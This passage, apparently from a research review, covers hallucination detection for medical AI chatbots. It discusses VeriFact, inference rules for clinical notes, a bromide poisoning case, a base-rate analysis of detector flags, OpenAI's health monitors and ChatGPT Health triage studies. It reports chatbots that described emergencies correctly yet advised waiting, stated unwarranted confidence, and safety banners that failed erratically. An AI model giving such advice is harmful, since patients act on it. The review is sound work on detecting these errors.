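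Retrieving more of the record improved performance the most, and performance was still improving at 50 statements. Searching the patient's earlier hospital stays also helped. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by the patients' own doctors, who knew things that the available records lacked. Even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one verdict, agreement with clinicians was about 79%. VeriFact also tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed", so a patient could be told that their record contradicts a statement when the record just doesn't mention it.

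VeriFact treats the record as true, although records contain mistaken diagnoses and out-of-date entries that staff have copied from note to note. A doctor may correct an error in a later note, but the search can still return the earlier note. For a patient new to a hospital, VeriFact would label most true statements as not addressed. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* adds that VeriFact has no built-in way to identify which facts matter most for a patient's care.

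### Should a sound inference count as a hallucination?

BN and colleagues counted inferences as errors. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that this penalizes good clinical writing. They work for Augnito, which makes software for clinical notes. They studied SOAP notes, which record a visit under four headings: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan.

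In the main example, a man has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, often without food. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease. The note also lists the man's blood pressure medicine as lisinopril, although he called it by its brand name, Zestril.

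Vachhani and colleagues had a judge model check the notes from 100 consultations under two rules. Under the literal rule, the judge flagged anything the transcript did not explicitly contain. Under the other rule, it accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and medically reasonable inferences, and could look up medical terms.

| Who judged, and how | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Model, literal rule | 35.2% |
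| Model, inferences allowed | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The literal rule is wrong about Zestril, because the two names refer to the same drug. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the drop came from allowing inferences, because the researchers added the medical lookup and made other changes at the same time. The second judge and the annotators had similar averages, but they may have flagged different claims, since two judges could each flag 10% of claims and have none in common.

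The paper's example supports a stricter rule. The note gives the man's age as 54, which nobody mentions in the transcript, although it may have come from his chart. It records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. The second judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

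Standard phrases in a note are reasonable guesses, but a later reader will take them for things that someone asked about or observed. Fox and colleagues found 42 cases, from ten remote consultations, in which the note presented the patient's account as physical examination findings. A judge that accepts standard phrases could miss some of these cases. Plausibility is also a weak test because language models' inventions usually sound plausible. Asgari and colleagues required explicit support before a note could state a cause.

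The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of software. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. Told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, it confirmed 9.3%. Told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. ("Strict" has opposite meanings in the two studies. The literal rule is strict with the note and flags more, while Fox and colleagues' strict instruction is strict with the accusation and flags less.)

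Fox and colleagues don't regard either result as the true rate. Two clinicians judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which supports the broader count. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they reviewed, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the software flagged.

Different parts of the note seem to need different rules. Statements about what the patient said, what the clinician found and which medicines the patient takes should need explicit support, allowing for synonyms. A diagnosis can be an inference if the note marks it as one. This would preserve the clinical reasoning that Vachhani and colleagues want to protect, while still letting readers distinguish it from observation.

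### From visit notes to live chat

The same distinction applies in a chat, where it matters more because no clinician corrects the text. If the man with stomach pain had asked a chatbot, "this could be an ulcer" would be a fair inference. A reply that referred to "your ulcer" would state that inference as a fact about him, and he might repeat it to his doctor as a diagnosis.

Patients can be vague. If the woman had written only that an antibiotic once gave her a rash, the conversation would neither support nor contradict a reply that called her allergic to penicillin. A useful reply would ask which antibiotic it was. A transcript of a consultation often contains that question and its answer, because a clinician was there to ask it.

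A detector that only looks for supporting words can also be misled when people correct themselves. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded the thumb splint as treatment given. Such a detector would find the splint in the transcript and could approve the note. In a chat, the detector has to update its list of facts whenever the patient changes an earlier statement.

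Services such as ChatGPT Health now let people connect their medical records, so a chatbot may read that a patient has a penicillin allergy while she insists that she has none. She may have forgotten a childhood reaction, or the entry may be wrong. The detector should report the conflict instead of assuming that either source is right, so that the chatbot can ask her about it. Until she answers, the reply should treat her as allergic.

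The dataset ArchEHR-QA comes closer to this setting. It pairs questions from health forums with hospital records (*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, 2025). *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a version with 167 cases, in which one task is to link each sentence of a clinician's answer to the sentences in the record that support it. However, the questions and records come from different people, so the dataset cannot show what happens when patients disagree with their own records.

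The closest test of this kind of checking on real messages comes from Stanford, where a language model drafts replies to patients for clinicians to edit. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a second model check the drafts against the patient's message and information from the record, such as the last note and earlier messages. A physician reviewed 100 drafts and found errors in 57. The checker identified 29% of the specific errors the physician had marked. When it was also given up to five similar messages with the clinicians' replies, it identified 58%, and 44% of its flags were correct.

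These figures cover 59 kinds of error, including poor tone and breaches of office procedure, so they are not detection rates for hallucinations. They do show that access to the record does not make a checker reliable. The past replies generally concerned other patients, so they probably helped by showing how clinicians handle such messages.

A connected record also makes it possible for a draft to contain another patient's data. The checker flagged this error less often in drafts that clinicians used than in those they discarded, so clinicians may be noticing it. A patient would probably notice the wrong name in a greeting, but might not realize that a test result belonged to someone else.

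Testing claims one by one also misses any patient fact that the reply ignores, as when it recommends amoxicillin without mentioning allergies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' audit, reports that LLM judges overlook omissions in clinical notes, and that asking about each expected fact separately recovers many of them. A chat detector could similarly go through the list of patient facts and use a drug reference to check whether the reply is safe given each one.

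## What happens when detection runs in a chat with a patient?

Most researchers test detectors on stored replies, where a mistake only lowers the detector's score. In a live chat, a missed error reaches the patient, and a false alarm can delay or remove a good answer. Leaving the checking to patients would require the least extra work, since they already read every reply.

### Why patients cannot do the checking

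Laypeople found fewer hallucinations than experts did in Agarwal and colleagues' test, and users' ratings of custom medical GPTs were almost unrelated to accuracy scores. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomized study of what people do with a chatbot's advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

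The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When given the whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They did so in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, and participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The first drop suggests that the models did not get the information they needed, and the second suggests that participants often did not adopt a correct suggestion. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models. All four groups were about equally poor at choosing what to do, with 43% of choices correct overall.

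In the same study, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words and got opposite advice. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would have changed the answer. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident." Some users steered a conversation away from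 a mistake, so patients do catch errors, but not reliably.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might read more carefully or panic. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions. The researchers measured how good people's decisions were, not whether they could identify a false statement. Still, someone who cannot tell a relevant diagnosis from an irrelevant one has little chance of noticing that ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin.

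Simulated patients are a poor substitute for people in such tests. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to people's scores on that task. A detector that works well in simulated conversations therefore still needs testing with people.

### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

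Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. The man developed hallucinations and tried to leave the hospital. He spent three weeks there, partly under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered and was still stable two weeks after going home.

The doctors never saw the conversation, but they inferred from the dates that the patient used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read in its reply that bromide can replace chloride, though they thought the reply was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

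So nobody can tell whether the man read a hallucination. If the reply recommended bromide as a seasoning, it contained a dangerous factual error, and a check against a toxicology reference should have caught it. If it listed bromide as a substitute in cleaning products, the statement may have been true, and the fault would be an omission, which a claim-by-claim check misses. In either case, the chatbot might have prevented the poisoning by asking what the substitute was for.

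An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth reported in October 2026 that he had put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the error, and Illingworth now thinks the main problem is what the answers leave out. The test was informal, but it fits the view that omissions can remain after a model stops making a particular false statement.

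eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* describes a Florida lawsuit in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. An allegation is weaker evidence than a published case report, but the lawsuit may produce a chat log, which the bromide report lacks.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 health replies, and 2% of them (200) contain a hallucination. A detector with 80% sensitivity catches 160 of these and misses 40. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 980 of the 9,800 replies without hallucinations. Only 160 of its 1,140 flags, or 14%, are correct.

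In general,

share of flags that are right = s × h / (s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h))

where h is the share of replies with a hallucination, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Caught | Missed | Good replies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2%, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%) | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.5% of replies hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 995 | 4% |
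| 5% hallucinated | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| 20% hallucinated | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% |
| Sensitivity 50% | 100 | 100 | 980 | 9% |
| Sensitivity 95% | 190 | 10 | 980 | 16% |
| Specificity 80% | 160 | 40 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Specificity 99% | 160 | 40 | 98 | 62% |

Higher sensitivity protects patients from more errors but barely changes the share of flags that are correct. Specificity affects that share much more because it applies to the 9,800 good replies. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would have to be about 98.4%. Semantic entropy and DAS, the system with seven checkers, each had a specificity of about 80% in their tests.

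The first rows also show that a flag becomes less likely to be correct as a chatbot improves. An operator that upgrades its model and keeps the same detector will have fewer hallucinations to detect but almost as many false alarms.

A reply that passes the detector is safer than an unchecked one, but it can still contain a hallucination. Of the 8,860 replies that pass in the first row, 40 contain one, or 0.45%, compared with 2% of unchecked replies. If one hallucination in ten could seriously hurt someone, and the detector catches those as often as the others, it catches 16 dangerous replies and misses four. Those 16 are among 1,140 flagged replies, so a reviewer would read about 71 flagged replies for each dangerous one.

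A second check on the flagged replies can remove many false alarms. If another detector has the same sensitivity and specificity, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it confirms 128 of the 160 correct flags and 98 of the 980 false ones. Then 57% of the remaining flags are right, but the number of missed hallucinations rises from 40 to 72. The second check runs on only 11% of replies, so it can be slow and expensive. However, two language models may make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

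### What to do with a flag

Once a detector flags a reply, the software can block it, rewrite it, warn the patient, ask the patient a question or pass the reply to a clinician. The patient has to wait for the check unless the software shows the reply immediately and corrects it later. A late correction is risky when the patient can act on the advice within a minute, such as by taking a painkiller.

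| Response | Further delay | Main cost | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | None | The patient gets no answer | A good answer disappears |
| Rewrite it | Time to write and check a new version | More computing | A good answer may get worse |
| Warn the patient | Almost none | Patients may come to ignore warnings | The patient may reject sound advice |
| Ask the patient | At least one more message | The patient's time and patience | An unnecessary question |
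| Pass it to a clinician | Minutes to days | Staff time | A clinician reads a sound reply |

Blocking a reply makes sense for a few clear dangers, such as a dose above the limit in a drug reference. As a general policy, it would remove too many correct answers, as Obeso and colleagues found with their probe. A patient who gets no reply may also turn to a worse source or ignore a symptom that needs care.

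Rewriting works best when the detector has found evidence that contradicts a claim. For the woman with the toothache, the software could replace the sentence that calls ibuprofen safe with the interaction warning from a drug reference and leave the rest unchanged. The new version also needs checking, because rewriting made some answers worse in Vladika and colleagues' tests. If the detector has only measured uncertainty, the rewrite has no evidence to draw on and may replace one guess with another.

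A warning is easy to add, but it leaves the patient to decide whether to trust the reply, and she is the person least able to judge that. A general notice that the reply may contain errors gives her nothing to check. She would know what to avoid if the warning were specific, for example that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin, but software that can supply that detail could correct the reply instead.

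The evidence on how patients respond to poor advice is discouraging but indirect. In the published review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, a reviewer pointed to an earlier study in which patients were equally likely to follow a language model's medical advice whatever its quality. That finding concerns the quality of the advice, so it does not settle whether a clear warning would change what patients do. An operator could test this by showing a warning to a random subset of patients and comparing what they do next with what the other patients do.

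Showing patients the chatbot's own confidence would be a poor substitute for a warning. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct recommendations and 76.1% for wrong ones, and it did not predict accuracy among replies to the same case. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were high. All 23 replies that underestimated an emergency had high ratings, which would have wrongly reassured a patient who saw them.

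When only the patient knows the missing fact, the best response is to ask her. But in Bean and colleagues' sample, nine of the 16 people who left something out never supplied it, so the chatbot has to ask for the specific fact. It should also give urgent advice before the question, so that someone with signs of a heart attack doesn't have to answer three messages before reading that they need an ambulance.

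Clinicians can judge a reply better than any of these automatic responses, but there are not enough of them. If a clinician needed two minutes per flag, the 1,140 flags from 10,000 replies would take 38 hours. The second automatic check would reduce that to 226 flags, or about seven and a half hours. A small service could have clinicians review its most serious flags. Clinicians at Stanford already read each AI-drafted reply before sending it. That works because patients expect to wait for an answer from their doctor's office, while chatbot users expect one within seconds.

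Outside researchers have tested one live warning in ChatGPT Health, a banner that directs people in a suicidal crisis to a helpline. They sent 224 messages based on seven scenarios. In one scenario, the person had identified a method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message had no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included them. The banner never appeared in two other scenarios where the person had identified a method, but it appeared in 23 of 32 replies to a person who had not identified one.

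Mount Sinai's press release on the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), quotes one of the researchers describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk." "Erratic" fits the counts better, because the banner also did not appear in two scenarios without a method. The lesson for hallucination warnings is that irrelevant details in a message, here normal-looking test results, can stop a warning from appearing.

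### What OpenAI's live monitoring shows

OpenAI runs automatic checks on health conversations as they happen. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that "privacy-preserving monitors" track possible factual problems in the replies. The share of health replies with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a new model available to free users.

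This evidence is useful because it comes from the questions people actually ask, which no benchmark reproduces. With billions of messages a week, a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But a flag marks only a possible error. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reported the figure as a fall in the rate of incorrect health statements, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

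OpenAI's announcement does not give the share of replies the monitors flagged before or after the fall. It could have dropped from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. The announcement also omits the monitors' sensitivity and specificity, so readers could not tell how many replies were wrong even if they had the absolute rates.

The size of the fall does give a rough limit on how many of the monitors' original flags were false. Suppose they flagged 10 of every 100 replies at first and 2.9 later, and wrongly flagged the same share of good replies throughout. That share cannot be much above 2.9%, because false flags alone would then exceed the later total. So no more than about three of the original ten flags were false. The same reasoning holds for any starting rate. The detector in the earlier example could not have produced a 71% fall, because it flags 10% of good replies however few errors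 there are.

The inference fails if the false alarm rate changed along with the model. Shorter or more hedged replies contain fewer claims to flag, and the monitors might be worse at detecting the new model's errors. OpenAI could rule out these explanations by having physicians mark random samples of replies from before and after the change, including unflagged ones.

OpenAI has published absolute rates for an earlier set of models, although for ChatGPT conversations on all subjects. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5, gives these figures:

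| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Replies with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, faster version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Equivalent figures for health alone would show whether the 71% fall started from a high rate or a low one.

The June announcement does not explain what happens after the monitors flag a reply. They may only produce statistics, which would help future patients by improving the models but would not help the person reading the flagged reply. Physicians have also reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, at a rate of one every few minutes. Even at one a minute, they would review only about 10,000 a week, which is too few to protect individual patients, though the reviews can improve training and testing.

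In another test, physicians compared GPT-5.5 Instant's replies with replies other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. They rated the model's replies higher and found that fewer of them missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context. The result comes from the model's developer, but it is a reminder that physicians' replies can also be flawed. The test did not measure how often the monitors catch the model's remaining errors.

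### True statements, dangerous advice

A reply can also describe a danger correctly and still advise the patient to wait. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found this in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, with and without findings such as test results, and varied each version in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a remark that played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to answer each of the 960 prompts with a short explanation and one of four letters:

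- A: monitor at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency room now.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, and for half the scenarios they accepted either of two neighboring letters. When only D was correct, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent letter 52% of the time. It also made the opposite mistake, recommending a doctor's visit in 65% of replies about conditions that people could safely watch at home.

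In one emergency, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Blood oxygen is low, and carbon dioxide is slightly raised, a sign that the lungs are failing to keep up. One reply described the condition as "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, but still gave C as the answer because the patient could speak in full sentences. In the other emergency, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. Some replies named the condition correctly but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

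A hallucination detector would probably pass these replies. The patient can speak in full sentences, the carbon dioxide is slightly raised, and ketoacidosis can get worse, so the explanations agree with both the conversation and medical references. The error is in what the replies recommend based on these facts. To catch it, a detector would have to treat "this patient can wait a day or two" as a claim, find the guideline for the condition and apply it to the patient's findings, which is closer to repeating the triage than to checking a statement.

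Accurate but reassuring test results may have contributed to the error. ChatGPT Health underestimated the ketoacidosis in five of 16 replies when the prompt included test results, and in none of 16 when it did not. Several of the five described a normal potassium or kidney result as reassuring. The sample is small, but the difference is a reason to test whether more patient data always makes advice safer.

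### How far the 52% can be trusted

The headline figure, 33 of 64 replies, comes from only two scenarios, asthma (28 of the 33) and ketoacidosis (five). After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones, namely stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 replies. Across all six emergencies, it underestimated the urgency in 33 of 192 replies, or 17%, though OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds.

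The same reviewer objected that the 16 variations hardly affected most answers, so the study did not really contain 960 separate tests. Reviewers also thought the prompts didn't resemble what patients write, and pointed out that a single-letter answer leaves no room for conditional advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that standard prompts let them isolate the effect of each variation, and reframed the study as a stress test. They also argued that their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real patients give messier information.

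In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of the format directly. They gave the study's scenarios to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models underestimated the same two emergencies.

| Message | Answer | Urgency underestimated |
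|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

The higher rates for free text partly reflect the scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as a miss advised same-day care, often telling the patient to go to the emergency room if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two judge models had to assign this advice an answer letter and chose C. A physician on the research team read a sample of 23 free-text answers to the study's scenarios and considered 20 of them safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study that the asthma case could only be D.

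These results cast doubt on 52% as an estimate of how often chatbots mishandle emergencies, and they don't support the claim that it is a lower bound. But they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself, and in every format, the six models usually underestimated how urgent the asthma case was when it came without test results. Whether that was a mistake depends on which physicians are right about the case.

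OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that it did not reflect typical use. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it at the time. Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, adds that OpenAI continually updates the model. The company had also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but patients will still ask it whether to go to the hospital.

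The objection about follow-up questions is partly valid. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. The original prompt told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. But neither study shows that a longer conversation would have fixed the errors, and Bean and colleagues' participants often made poor decisions even though they could talk to the chatbot for as long as they wanted. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted answers to the chatbot's questions, so that researchers can score the advice given at the end of a conversation instead of the first reply.

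For clear emergencies, a simpler safeguard could run alongside a hallucination detector. Physicians could list conditions and findings that always require emergency care, and software could check whether any reply that mentions one tells the patient to get that care. This check would have caught the replies that named ketoacidosis and advised waiting. It would help less with the asthma case, because physicians would first have to agree on which findings make it an emergency.
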